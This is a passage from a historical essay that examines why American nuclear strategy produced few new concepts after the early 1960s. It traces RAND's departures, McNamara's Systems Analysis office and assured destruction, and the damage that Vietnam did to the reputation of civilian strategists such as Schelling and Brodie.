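Several leading strategists had also left before the vote. Hitch and Rowen went to Washington in 1961, and Kahn left the same year to found a think tank, the Hudson Institute. Nathan Leites, whose 1951 study of the Soviet leadership's rules of conduct had inspired many colleagues, took a chair at the University of Chicago in 1962. Wohlstetter left in 1963. Brodie stayed until 1966, and Marshall remained into the 1970s.

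These departures matter more than the budget shares because there were so few strategists. If Marshall was right that RAND never had more than about 25 real strategists at a time, they made up at most about 2 percent of its nearly 1,200 staff in 1966. RAND could have kept them all through almost any change in its finances, and the resignation of half a dozen could remove most of its capacity for new nuclear theory without visibly changing its accounts.

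Hounshell gives shares of spending but no totals, so it is harder to tell whether defence research shrank in absolute terms. If military work fell from 95 percent of RAND's effort to about half of its spending, total spending would have had to grow by about 90 percent after inflation for military work to stay the same size. Growth that large seems unlikely in the 1970s, so defence research probably did shrink.

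But much defence research had nothing to do with nuclear strategy. In 1966 RAND's experts were studying how to fight guerrillas, and RAND teams had been in Vietnam for five years. RAND's timeline of its achievements includes research in 1964 that shaped NATO's strategy of flexible response, which offered alternatives to immediate nuclear retaliation. The next entry on nuclear strategy is from 1984 and concerns missile defence. The defence entries in between cover subjects such as the volunteer army and terrorism. RAND chose these highlights to show its range, so the twenty-year gap exaggerates the decline in its work on nuclear strategy, but it would be odd for RAND to leave out an important new theory of deterrence if it had produced one.

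Builder's essay follows a similar pattern. He picks one example of bold thinking for the Air Force from each decade: the bomber bases in the 1950s, large floating bases for aircraft and supplies in the 1960s, and pilotless aircraft in the 1970s. After the 1950s, RAND's staff still had original ideas that annoyed the Air Force, but the ones he picks are about conventional war.

### A gap left by the Air Force

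This suggests that domestic research partly filled a gap that the Air Force had left. RAND's space research also faded before the trustees voted. Bruno Augenstein, who worked on it, calls the years from 1946 to the early 1960s a golden age, and credits the unusually close contact between RAND, the Air Force and industry. Hounshell says RAND lost its leading role in missiles because the Air Force built up its own research staff in the 1950s and hired a private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to manage the development of its long-range missile. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in 1957, several RAND researchers moved to NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency.

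Something similar may have happened to strategic analysis a few years later. RAND had shown its sponsor how useful the work was, and the sponsor and the rest of the Pentagon wanted to do more of it in-house. If so, RAND lost its special position and some of its best people because of its success. Still, RAND could apparently have carried on as a military research organisation when the trustees chose to diversify. Collbohm was content to turn down domestic work in 1965, and in 1966 *Time* reported that RAND had nearly 1,200 staff.

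The 1980s offer a rough test of how much the money mattered. During Ronald Reagan's military build-up, national security rose to about 80 percent of RAND's budget. If a shortage of defence money had caused the shortage of theory, new concepts should have returned with the money. By Betts's account, they mostly did not. The money may have come with more restrictions than in 1950, but according to RAND's anniversary volume, the Air Force still gave its analysts a broad mandate and considerable freedom to define their studies. Even allowing for the volume's celebratory tone, it seems a strategist with a new idea would still have had somewhere to work on it.

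RAND's troubles could explain only part of the slowdown. Of the nine works that brought new concepts into the debate between 1946 and 1962, only three came mainly from RAND staff: the Wohlstetter team's studies, Kahn's book and Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* owed something to his time there. Osgood, Kissinger and Snyder never depended on the Air Force contract, and work in the universities slowed too.

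## How McNamara's Pentagon took strategic analysis in-house

RAND's finances cannot explain why new concepts became rare around 1962, but a change in Washington at about that time might. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defense in January 1961 and hired civilians from RAND to help him run the Pentagon. Within a few years they were doing inside the government much of the analysis that the Air Force had once paid RAND to do.

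### Who went to Washington

Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, became the Pentagon's comptroller, which put him in charge of its budget. Alain Enthoven, who had worked at RAND from 1956 to 1960, ran a systems analysis group under him. In 1965 McNamara made the group a separate office, with Enthoven as its first assistant secretary. Henry Rowen went to the office for International Security Affairs, which dealt with allies. Opponents disparagingly called them and McNamara's other young advisers the "Whiz Kids".

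William Kaufmann came to the Pentagon as a consultant. According to Li's Columbia undergraduate thesis, *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (2018), he went on to serve seven secretaries of defense, drafting speeches, reports and memoranda for them, and called himself a "ghost-writer".

Kaufmann's most important work came early. He had helped develop a strategy called counterforce/no cities while outside the government. Under it, American forces would attack Soviet military targets but spare Soviet cities, to give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. He briefed McNamara on it in February 1961, and Air & Space Forces Magazine dates McNamara's adoption to the same month. McNamara announced the policy in June 1962, in a University of Michigan speech that Kaufmann helped draft.

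### A memorandum for every budget

Before 1961, each service received a share of the defence budget and largely decided for itself how to spend it. Hitch brought in the planning, programming and budgeting system, which Johnson later extended to the civilian agencies. The system grouped weapons by purpose rather than by service and projected their costs several years ahead. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines became competing ways to do the same job, so officials could ask what another billion dollars would buy from each. In 1949, Brodie had wanted service chiefs to ask that kind of question.

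The Systems Analysis office drafted memoranda to the president for each year's budget, in which McNamara set out what the services had asked for, what he recommended, and why. The Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), the memorandum on nuclear forces, went through drafts in July, October and November. The services had proposed spending $50.5 billion over the five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He refused the Army's request to deploy the Nike-X missile defence system, which would have cost $12.7 billion. He also refused to begin full-scale development of a new Air Force bomber, which would have cost about $8.9 billion to develop and deploy, and turned down 12 squadrons of interceptor aircraft.

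McNamara's case against buying more bombers illustrates the method. The Air Force valued bombers partly as insurance in case the missiles failed, so the analysts calculated how badly the missiles would have to fail before bombers became the cheaper insurance. If the bombers faced existing Soviet air defences, the missiles would have to perform less than about half as well as expected. If the bombers faced the better defences that the Soviet Union might build, the missiles would have to perform less than about 30 percent as well as expected. An officer who wanted a large new bomber force as insurance therefore had to claim that the missiles would do worse than that. McNamara still wanted a few hundred bombers, because the Soviet Union would then have to spend money defending against both aircraft and missiles.

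The work was careful, and much of it could hardly have been done outside the Pentagon, but it started from the choices in that year's budget. The 1965 memorandum listed seven issues, all about whether or when to develop, buy or keep particular weapons or defences.

### From "what deters?" to "how much is enough?"

In 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen had asked a different question, whether the prospect of ten million Soviet deaths, a common benchmark in the debate, would always deter Soviet leaders. They doubted it, and so criticized minimum deterrence, the theory that a small retaliatory force would be enough. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might think that waiting risked far more deaths, a comparison Wohlstetter had stressed in *Foreign Affairs*. Calculations about weapons cannot settle what those leaders would expect.

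During the 1960 election campaign, Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. In the WGBH interview clip *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalls that checking this "missile gap" was his first order of business as secretary of defense, and that within three or four weeks he and his deputy found a gap in America's favour. The services were still asking for more, so the urgent question for him was when to stop buying.

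Under counterforce, each new Soviet missile was another target, so the American force would need to grow with the Soviet one. The Air Force could use the doctrine to justify larger budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives this as one reason McNamara turned away from counterforce in December 1963, though it says his reasons are not altogether clear. He announced the change in February 1965 but left the war plan as it was.

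The new standard was assured destruction, which required the United States to keep enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. Limiting damage to the United States if deterrence failed became a secondary aim, to consider once assured destruction was secure. The Defense Department's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarized McNamara's view that people might disagree about the size of the force but generally agreed that it should at least meet this standard.

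McNamara told President Johnson in 1965 that nobody could, or needed to, specify exactly how much destruction would deter an attack. But the Pentagon still needed a figure to decide what forces to buy. According to *How much is enough?* (1971), Enthoven and Smith's account of the Systems Analysis office, the standard became the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. That meant killing roughly 50 to 60 million people, five or six times the benchmark that Wohlstetter and Rowen had found unreliable. Enthoven and Smith call the figure a judgment by McNamara, which the president and Congress accepted.

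### The damage curve

Enthoven and Smith supported this judgment with a table of how much damage different numbers of warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union. They counted warheads in one-megaton equivalents. One equivalent is a warhead, or several smaller ones, able to destroy the same area as a one-megaton bomb. The last column, which is not in their book, shows the additional deaths per warhead added at each step.

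| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 32,500 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 17,500 |

The first 100 warheads exceed the standard for industrial destruction, and 200 meet the lower end of the standard for deaths. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 warheads destroys only another 1 percent of Soviet industry.

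Enthoven later called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument in an American Heritage interview from about 1985, *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. The curve of targets destroyed against money spent eventually flattens because the missiles have already hit everything worth hitting.

Going from 400 to 800 warheads adds little industrial damage, but it kills another 22 million people, about as many as going from 200 to 400. Deaths rise more slowly after that but are still rising at 1,600 warheads. The claim that doubling 400 warheads adds little therefore holds for deaths only if another 22 million would make no difference to a Soviet leader already facing 74 million. That may well be right, but the table cannot establish it.

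The figures also varied. In 1965 the analysts stopped counting war industries separately, which lowered their estimates of industrial damage. McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in September 1967 that 400 warheads would kill "over one-third" of the Soviet population, while the figure in the book is 30 percent. These differences hardly mattered to his argument, since American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, more than five times as many.

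### Why the curve settled the argument

A general who wanted a larger force could dispute the estimates, but the Systems Analysis office knew them better than almost anyone, and changing them by a few percent would not alter the shape of the curve. He could say that 25 percent was too low to deter the Soviet Union, but then he would need a better number, and he had no more evidence about Soviet leaders than McNamara had. Or he could say that a nuclear force should not be measured by how many civilians it could kill, and that the United States should be able to destroy Soviet weapons and protect its own people. But McNamara's analysts had found that the Soviet Union could cancel out such efforts for less than the United States would spend on them.

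These replies showed that buying more forces was hard to justify within the budget process, but not that assured destruction would deter an attack in a crisis. The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which the State Department later published, says that deterrence must work even when leaders in a crisis see little alternative to war, a point Wohlstetter had made in 1959. But McNamara treated a large enough capacity for destruction as sufficient to meet that requirement, and the rest of the document is mostly about forces.

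The remaining argument was about how many warheads would survive a Soviet attack, work properly and get through Soviet defences. The 1965 and 1966 memoranda examine what would happen if the Soviet Union put several accurate warheads on each large missile and also built missile defences. This was a real problem, but it was one for engineers and analysts with access to intelligence estimates, and solving it required no new theory of deterrence.

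Outside the government, people could still attack the standard itself. McNamara used the same figures as Enthoven and Smith in his annual statements to Congress, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book says that the figures were publicly debated. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to form the acronym MAD, which he meant as an insult. So the curve ended the debate mainly among the people responsible for writing the next budget, who by then included several who might have reopened it.

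### How many writers the Pentagon took

The simplest way McNamara's Pentagon could have slowed the field is by hiring the people who wrote in it. The dates fit quite well. Books published in 1960 and 1961 were mostly written before their authors joined the Pentagon, so a shortage of authors from 1961 would start to show a year or two later, which is about when new concepts became rare.

Of the well-known people behind the new concepts of 1946 to 1962, only Kaufmann and Rowen took up Pentagon work in 1961. Kahn, Brodie and Wohlstetter did not take Pentagon jobs, Schelling stayed at Harvard and advised the government part-time, and Osgood and Snyder remained academics. Morton Halperin, who had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling, joined the Defense Department in 1966.

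Strategists who stayed outside government also produced new ideas more slowly than before, with the possible exception of Schelling and his *Arms and Influence*. This suggests that the decline did not happen mainly because others were busy in Washington.

The move may have hurt the field more by drawing away people who might have become theorists. While at RAND, Enthoven and Rowen wrote *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) for professional economists. In the Pentagon, Enthoven wrote for McNamara. He left in January 1969, became a health care economist, and told American Heritage that he had not been closely involved in defence since. Hitch went on to run the University of California. Both men applied what they had learned about nuclear strategy at RAND mostly to decisions, and Enthoven's book with Smith describes how the office made those decisions. Nobody can say what they would have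 written otherwise, and economists with their skills might have left nuclear strategy anyway.

### What office work did to their ideas

People who stayed in the field also had less freedom to choose their questions once they worked for the secretary. Wohlstetter's team had spent three years on the bases study and changed the question along the way, whereas the Systems Analysis office worked on an annual budget cycle. Its staff made their own estimates of weapons costs, because the services tended to understate them, and studied the intelligence data themselves rather than accept the services' summaries. McNamara's department also closed unneeded bases over the protests of local senators. All this saved money but left less time to think about the purpose of threats.

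Kaufmann is the best test because he had produced an important theory before he joined. Li argues that Kaufmann never fully believed in the nuclear war scenarios he helped the secretaries describe, and that he argued more boldly for spending on conventional forces after moving to the Brookings Institution. This suggests that working for the secretary affected what he said in public. His 1964 book, *The McNamara Strategy*, explained the secretary's policies to the public and did not offer a new theory of deterrence.

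But the argument Kaufmann made at Brookings was an old one. According to Li, Kaufmann's 1954 essay against massive retaliation already called for stronger conventional forces and less reliance on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon may have led him to say less in public, but there is little sign that it kept any new ideas from being heard.

### The military's resentment

Enthoven thought officers were as intelligent as other professionals but preferred the weapons they had trained with. The generals and admirals who bargained over the services' money ran bombers and aircraft carriers, so nobody spoke for a new weapon such as Polaris. He saw independent civilians as a way to correct this, but the officers, understandably, disagreed.

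Before 1961, RAND's discretion helped it stay on good terms with the Air Force. Its analysts gave unwelcome advice, such as their support for Polaris, in confidence and did not speak to the press, the Army or the Navy. Enthoven called this one of the conditions of their freedom. After 1961 some of the same people used similar arguments to help McNamara cancel the B-70 bomber, and he recalled that the change surprised the analysts as well as the Air Force.

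By the second half of the decade, the Air Force's suspicion of McNamara's analysts was serious. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who had become an analyst, says that three analysts from McNamara's office visited the Strategic Air Command. They wrote a report that criticized the assumptions behind the SIOP and recommended a thorough review. General John McConnell, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Kent that the real aim was to have the war planners declared inept and give their job to civilians under the secretary. McConnell said he had this from a reliable source, but the story comes only from the Air Force's side of the dispute.

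This resentment gave the services a reason to hire their own analysts, and Kent was by then running a studies office for the Air Force. It also left the civilians dependent on the secretary's support. Enthoven complained that no powerful interest group wanted cost-effectiveness in defence, so the work needed a secretary who believed in it. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he promised to "root out the whiz-kid approach", according to Enthoven, and in effect handed decisions back to the military.

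This came too late to explain the shortage of new concepts, though. The worst of it was in the late 1960s, several years after the shortage began. It could help explain why the field did not recover quickly.

### Ideas that came from inside the building

The Pentagon also produced ideas, some of them good. In the early 1960s Kent worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, whose staff competed with the Systems Analysis office. Brown asked him to compare every way of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack: attacking Soviet weapons, shooting down bombers and missiles, warning systems, and shelters. Kent spent most of a year on the comparison and found that the Soviet Union could overcome any American spending on limiting damage by launching a larger attack, at lower cost.

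McNamara's 1965 memorandum includes figures for a similar comparison. The most expensive damage-limitation programme, at $35.7 billion over ten years, would reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike in 1975 from 130–135 million to 50–80 million. If the Soviet Union responded with more missiles and defences of its own, a comparable American programme would leave 75–100 million dead, and the United States would have to spend another $11.7 billion to preserve assured destruction.

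The introduction to Kent's memoir credits his study with shifting policy toward a secure second-strike force and laying the conceptual foundation for arms control between the two sides. This is generous, because Schelling and Halperin had published a book on arms control in 1961, and the second-strike force was Wohlstetter's idea. But Kent, a serving officer, added substantially to their work with an economic argument for why two hostile countries might both be better off without missile defences.

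In the 1966 memorandum, the analysts went further and tried to plan as a Soviet official would. They assumed that the Soviet Union spent about $30 billion extra over five years on missile defences and on multiple warheads for its biggest missiles. They estimated that after an American first strike, this force would kill less than 10 percent of Americans, on assumptions that a cautious Soviet planner might make. Such a planner would probably find this too little and spend the money on protecting his missiles instead. That would leave him less to threaten American missiles with, so the Soviet need for a secure force would limit the danger to the American one. The reasoning was thoughtful, but few people outside the Pentagon could have read it at the time.

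Enthoven's analysts also argued that NATO was less outnumbered in Europe than most people believed. The military usually compared the two sides by counting divisions. When the analysts counted men, tanks and guns instead, they found the sides about equal. This mattered for extended deterrence, because the threat to use nuclear weapons first was supposed to make up for NATO's weakness on the ground.

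If one counts work like this, the years after 1961 were more inventive than they appear from a list of published books. But this work mostly refined, tested or estimated the cost of ideas from the 1950s, in answer to questions about what to buy. The Systems Analysis office was good at finding out whether an existing idea would work. A scholar could have proposed a different account of what deters an attack, but the office did not need one to finish the budget.

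### Kuklick's doubt

This account assumes that the strategists' ideas influenced policy. The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006), a study of intellectuals and war from George Kennan to Henry Kissinger, that they mostly did not. In his view, the experts usually described and justified what politicians had decided on other grounds.

The history of assured destruction partly supports him. According to Enthoven, Kennedy and McNamara decided to speed up Polaris and Minuteman at the beginning of the administration. McNamara turned to assured destruction almost three years later, and in 1965 he told Johnson that the approved missile forces were much more than barely adequate for it. Since the planned force already exceeded the standard by a wide margin, the standard looks more like a reason to stop building than the source of the plan.

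Strategic theory seems to have had more influence on which weapons the United States bought than on how many. Enthoven said that opposition to the B-70 rested mainly on RAND's studies of bomber vulnerability. The administration also retired the B-47 early because it was vulnerable. Enthoven was defending his own record, but the reasoning is recognizably Wohlstetter's, and the Air Force had wanted the opposite decisions.

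Kuklick's argument suggests another reason for the slowdown, even if he overstates it. If officials wanted ideas mainly to explain and defend their decisions, they had less need for new ones once they had a set that worked. By 1965 McNamara could use assured destruction to answer the Air Force, Congress and the public, so he had little reason to ask for another theory.

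## How Vietnam damaged the strategists' standing

In March 1965 the United States began a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that lasted more than three and a half years and failed. The failure hurt the civilian strategists' reputation, partly because McNamara, who had brought several of them into government, was also running the war, and partly because some of their ideas seemed to be guiding it. How far those ideas did guide it is still in dispute.

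### From missiles to guerrillas

According to Betts, the rivalry between Washington and Moscow moved to the Third World after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and many strategists turned to counterinsurgency, or defeating guerrillas who live among the population. New nuclear concepts became rare around then, more than two years before the bombing. The war itself therefore cannot explain how the slowdown began, but a change of interest could help explain it.

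But few leading nuclear theorists seem to have become theorists of guerrilla war. The main theoretical works that Betts lists came from French and British veterans of colonial wars, such as David Galula and Robert Thompson. Professional analysts mostly wrote case studies of particular insurgencies, and the writers he names, such as Lucian Pye and Douglas Pike, were not known for work on deterrence. Wohlstetter discussed Vietnam with Thompson from the beginning of 1962 but did not produce a theory of insurgency. The new subject probably drew attention and recruits away from nuclear strategy more than it drew away the established theorists.

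RAND also worked on the war. *The Unchangeable War* (Jenkins, 1970), a RAND paper for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, contains the text of a talk by a consultant who had served in Vietnam as a Special Forces captain. Such work depended on knowing Vietnam, so an economist who could deduce the needs of a second-strike force from a few assumptions had no special advantage.

Ideas about guerrilla war were also much easier to prove wrong than ideas about nuclear war. Betts complains that most nonspecialists took Vietnam as the test of counterinsurgency theory and ignored Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, where governments had defeated insurgents.

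### Schelling and the bombing

Thomas Schelling was linked to the bombing mostly through his friend John McNaughton, with whom he had worked on the Marshall Plan in Paris in the late 1940s. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006), a critical essay on Schelling's career, says that Paul Nitze offered Schelling a job as his arms control deputy at the Pentagon when the Kennedy administration was taking office. Schelling declined, recommended McNaughton, a law professor at Harvard, and promised to advise him. McNaughton later succeeded Nitze as an assistant secretary of defense and became one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam. *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2022) includes him among three officials who played key roles in the escalation.

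Schelling had already described war as a violent kind of bargaining. He wanted an alternative to massive retaliation if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, and one possibility was "limited or graduated reprisals", which would cause some pain and threaten more. Officials who wanted to pressure North Vietnam without starting a much larger war could use the same reasoning. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, an excerpt from a 2005 article by the journalist Fred Kaplan, says that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964.

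Schelling's fullest account of coercion, *Arms and Influence* (1966), appeared a year after the bombing of North Vietnam began, but officials could have known its ideas earlier. In his reminiscence *Thomas C. Schelling*, Jervis (2016) says that much of the book's first draft was a top secret government report.

McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would make Hanoi understand the American signal and respond as Washington wanted. Schelling thought a campaign should last no more than a few weeks, but was otherwise "stumped", according to Kaplan's 1983 book on the strategists, which Sent follows. If that is right, the theory could not be put to use by its leading theorist in the first limited war on which his friends in government asked his advice.

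The bombing did not follow Schelling's advice closely either. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, lists the conditions he thought coercion needed. The two sides must have something to bargain over, and refusing must cost the enemy more than complying. The enemy must believe both the threat of more harm and the promise of relief, and must have a definite deadline that leaves enough time to comply. According to Sent, Schelling had told McNamara to give the campaign, called Rolling Thunder, three weeks to produce results. It went on until the end of October 1968, more than sixty times as long.

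The bombing also had mixed aims, which Sent lists as destroying North Vietnam's will to fight, destroying its industry and air defences, and stopping the flow of men and supplies to the South. Only the first is clearly coercion in Schelling's sense. He distinguished hurting people to change their behaviour from using brute force to take or destroy something, and cutting a supply route is brute force.

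Schelling also had doubts about the bombing campaign while it was going on. In the notes to a review of Desch's work, Freedman points out that *Arms and Influence* expresses uncertainty about the bombing as coercion. Schelling worried that the bombing had little to do with the fighting on the ground and that no diplomacy seemed to accompany it.

Jervis, whom Schelling had helped early in his career, argues instead that Johnson limited the bombing mainly to avoid drawing in China and to reduce criticism abroad. Declassified records show that the president lacked confidence in the campaign, and that any hope he had of winning came from knowing that the United States was stronger than North Vietnam. Jervis was a grateful friend writing just after Schelling's death, but his point about China is based on documents and explains the limits without relying on theory.

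Schelling more plausibly influenced the expectation that limited bombing would change Hanoi's mind than the decision to limit it. Military Strategy Magazine says that the extent of his involvement is unclear but that his theories presumably shaped what McNaughton expected of the bombing. Schelling later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War, and a 2006 biography by Robert Dodge vigorously disputes Kaplan's account. Kaplan's strongest claim, that Schelling's strategies "plunged our country into the war", overstates his influence. The evidence fits a smaller role, in which Schelling helped McNaughton, an important official, believe that a campaign limited for other reasons might still work. This resembles Kuklick's view that experts mostly explained decisions that politicians had made on other grounds.

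Schelling's later explanation of the failure is weak. Military Strategy Magazine quotes him as saying that Washington had wanted to convince the Vietnamese Communists that it could bear more pain than they could, "but they weren't rational". The Communists may instead have cared more about the outcome. A government fighting to unite its own country can reasonably accept losses that would make a distant power give up. By the 1970s, scholars of deterrence were saying that the stakes often mattered more than the balance of forces.

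### The break over Cambodia

In 1970 the Nixon administration sent troops into Cambodia, and Schelling stopped advising the government in protest. Sent says Schelling resigned as a consultant together with a group of Harvard scholars, and Military Strategy Magazine gives the same year and reason. Both accounts were written later, and neither quotes a statement by Schelling at the time. The protest came late, two years after he had testified in the Senate on behalf of the Johnson administration about its use of rational methods in defence policy.

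Sent says Schelling's resignation cut him off from classified information and from an audience that had always been interested in his work. This was a loss for a theorist who had drafted much of a book as a secret report. But his interests had already begun to shift. He published an essay on the value of saving lives in 1968 and his first models of racial segregation in 1969. Vietnam probably made him less likely to return to nuclear strategy, but it was not the only reason he left.

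### Critics before and after 1965

Some of the criticism was older than the war. The Atlantic's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, which seems to date from about 1963, complained that scholars and scientists had enlisted in a "paramilitary" that was neither military nor civilian. It argued that they gave possible wars an air of reason and had great influence because defence took most of the federal research budget. P. M. S. Blackett had attacked the nuclear strategists' reasoning even earlier.

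Philip Green's *Deadly Logic* appeared in 1966, after the escalation in Vietnam had begun, but it is about nuclear deterrence, and he probably wrote most of it before the war went badly. Green, a political scientist, argued that the theorists claimed a scientific authority they did not have and hid moral and political choices inside their calculations. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University, one of the new university centres for security research, supported his work, which suggests that people in the field were still confident enough to fund their critics.

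Vietnam gave such critics a much larger audience. The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* (1983) says that criticism of the war spread widely in Congress, the press and the universities only in late 1965, after the bombing had started and Johnson had sent 184,000 troops. George Kennan, the diplomat who coined the term "containment" for the policy of resisting Soviet expansion, was an exception who objected early.

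In April 1967 The New York Review of Books published a review of several books on strategy, including Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. The reviewer found Schelling lucid and his distinction between deterrence and compellence useful, but saw no sign that compellence was working in Vietnam, the one place where the United States had seriously tried it. Even if bombing made Hanoi give in, he added, the guerrillas in the South might keep fighting. More broadly, he suspected that theories of graduated escalation had helped get the country into the war. He thought their carefully marked steps between peace and all-out war may have led officials to believe that they could fight in Vietnam without seriously risking war with the Soviet Union or China.

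This is hard to reconcile with Jervis's evidence that Johnson worried a lot about China. The objection about the South is better because it holds whether or not Schelling influenced anyone. His theory was about how to make a government change its behaviour, but if the war in the South was largely a civil war, changing Hanoi's behaviour might not have ended it.

Conservatives and liberals both blamed Schelling. Conservatives thought his ideas about controlled force had led Johnson to increase the bombing slowly when a decisive attack might have worked. Liberals thought the same ideas had made the administration believe it could win.

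Jervis was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1960s, where protest had turned from civil rights to foreign policy. When Schelling came to lecture, Jervis urged his friends to go, hoping to show them that people who studied nuclear strategy were normal human beings. Schelling argued that the power to kill a whole population was not new, since the United States could have killed everyone in Japan after the war ended. This was a fair point against the popular idea of "overkill", but Jervis's friends were horrified when Schelling added that the United States could have done it "with icepicks".

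According to Jervis, many critics of the time failed to notice how much they agreed with Schelling. He too opposed the pursuit of nuclear superiority and plans for fighting a nuclear war, and his approach required the United States to understand its adversaries. But many opponents of the war had little reason to distinguish among strategists, since those at RAND had advised the government that was now bombing Vietnam.

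In a 1968 article that largely defended the strategists, Hedley Bull warned that their standing was insecure. Their basic question, he wrote, was "What shall the state do with its military force?", and people would not agree on the value of studying it as they agreed on the value of medicine or architecture. Doctors do not have to persuade anyone that sick people should get better. The strategists could answer a critic who found a mistake in their reasoning much more easily than one who thought nobody should do such work at all.

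### Gray and Brodie in *Foreign Policy*

In the autumn 1971 issue of *Foreign Policy*, the British scholar Colin Gray published "What RAND Hath Wrought". He was not hostile to strategy as a subject, but he thought the civilian strategists had been too confident that their theories would work as policy. *Remembering Colin Gray* (Heuser, Payne and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar complaint in his later work, where he criticized American "machine-mindedness", a habit of treating political problems as management or engineering problems.

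Bernard Brodie's "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" appeared in the next issue. The title counted Brodie among the strategists who had failed, but he blamed the economists in particular. Betts, drawing on this article and on Barry Steiner's book about Brodie, reports that Brodie was appalled by the economists' "astonishing lack of political sense" and their ignorance of diplomatic and military history. Brodie thought that people trained in a highly developed science tended to become arrogant about other subjects. "The Best and the Brainiest" (1973), a short piece in *Partisan Review*, similarly complained that most of the academic "experts" who had advised Kennedy and Johnson had never shown any range of political knowledge.

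Brodie had wanted strategy to become more like economics in 1949, so this was a striking change of mind. Betts connects it with Brodie's departure from RAND in 1966 for the University of California, Los Angeles. That suggests he had settled his view before the worst of the war, but the 1971 article may owe something to hindsight. Rivalry may also have played a part. When Schelling sent him an early paper on limited war in 1957, Brodie replied that he had dealt with many of the same issues several years before. He later called their relationship a "rugged friendship".

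The charge against the economists is partly fair. Rolling Thunder depended on how much North Vietnam's leaders would endure, and a historian of their long war against France might have judged that better. But Brodie's own record shows that knowing history was not enough. In a footnote to *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, published in 1966, he wrote that "imaginative use" of special nuclear weapons earlier in the war might have gone far toward defeating the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in the South. The New York Review of Books reviewer at first thought this was a joke. Schelling's doubts about the bombing, published the same year, now seem much sounder.

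Betts notes that the economist Charles Hitch, who later imposed economic analysis on the Pentagon's budget, had foreseen the problem in a 1960 article.

Brodie spent much of the rest of his life studying the relation between war and politics. According to *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015), Brodie's favourite among his books was *War and Politics*, published in 1973 as the American commitment to Vietnam was collapsing. He also worked with the historians Peter Paret and Michael Howard on a project to translate Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist who saw war as a way of pursuing political aims. Their translation of *On War* came out in 1976 and became widely read, but the planned six volumes never appeared.

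A reviewer in The New York Review of Books had blamed strategists for learning Clausewitz too well and coming to treat war as a substitute for diplomacy, while Brodie thought they had not learned enough from him. Both wanted more attention to politics, but Brodie's criticism implied that strategists should read more history, whereas the reviewer preferred the work of Klaus Knorr, a Princeton economist who had argued that military force was becoming less useful. Within about a decade, Betts says, Knorr was alarmed by how far others had taken that argument and was publishing second thoughts.

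Criticism like Gray's eventually helped to produce a new idea, strategic culture, meaning the ways in which a country's history and habits shape its leaders' thinking about force. If American strategists had wrongly assumed that everyone would reason as they did, someone needed to explain how other governments reasoned. Keith Payne, Gray's longtime colleague, credits him with introducing the study of strategic culture in 1981, though Jack Snyder had used the term in a RAND report in 1977. Both dates are long after the criticism began, so it weakened confidence in the old theory several years before anyone had much to put in its place.

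### Wohlstetter on the wrong lessons

At a Chicago conference on the lessons of Vietnam in June 1968, Albert Wohlstetter said that he disagreed with American policy there, but thought the worst of the war's disasters might be the lessons people drew from it (Wohlstetter 1968, *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*). American advisers in South Vietnam had already drawn the wrong lesson from the Korean War. They expected another conventional invasion from the north, so they organised about 140,000 South Vietnamese into large army divisions. These were badly suited to fighting guerrillas, and they gave their commanders so much independent power that military coups became more likely.

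Wohlstetter thought that people were about to make the same kind of mistake with Vietnam. He listed several conclusions he considered false, including that the United States had no valid interest in the security of distant peoples, and that massive retaliation had not been so bad after all. Another was that the country should worry only about direct attacks on its own territory, and rely on the Navy and long-range nuclear missiles to prevent them. He called this last view "a kind of SAC-SDS position", because it put the Strategic Air Command on the same side as Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group. He feared that such a retreat would encourage more countries to get nuclear weapons and make nuclear war more likely.

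Wohlstetter was at least as hard on the officials running the war. In his view, they kept asking how much force to use and whether to escalate, when the basic question was what the force was for. The United States could have tried to help build a government able to protect its people, which would have taken years and might have failed. Or it could have tried to destroy the enemy's forces, which would have needed far more troops than the public would accept and would have ruined much of the country it was trying to save. Washington chose the second aim and then repeatedly approved less force than its commanders said they needed. Wohlstetter called this "mini-brute force". He thought the bombing of the North was wrong even on its own terms, because it was a poor way to reduce the number of North Vietnamese troops in the South.

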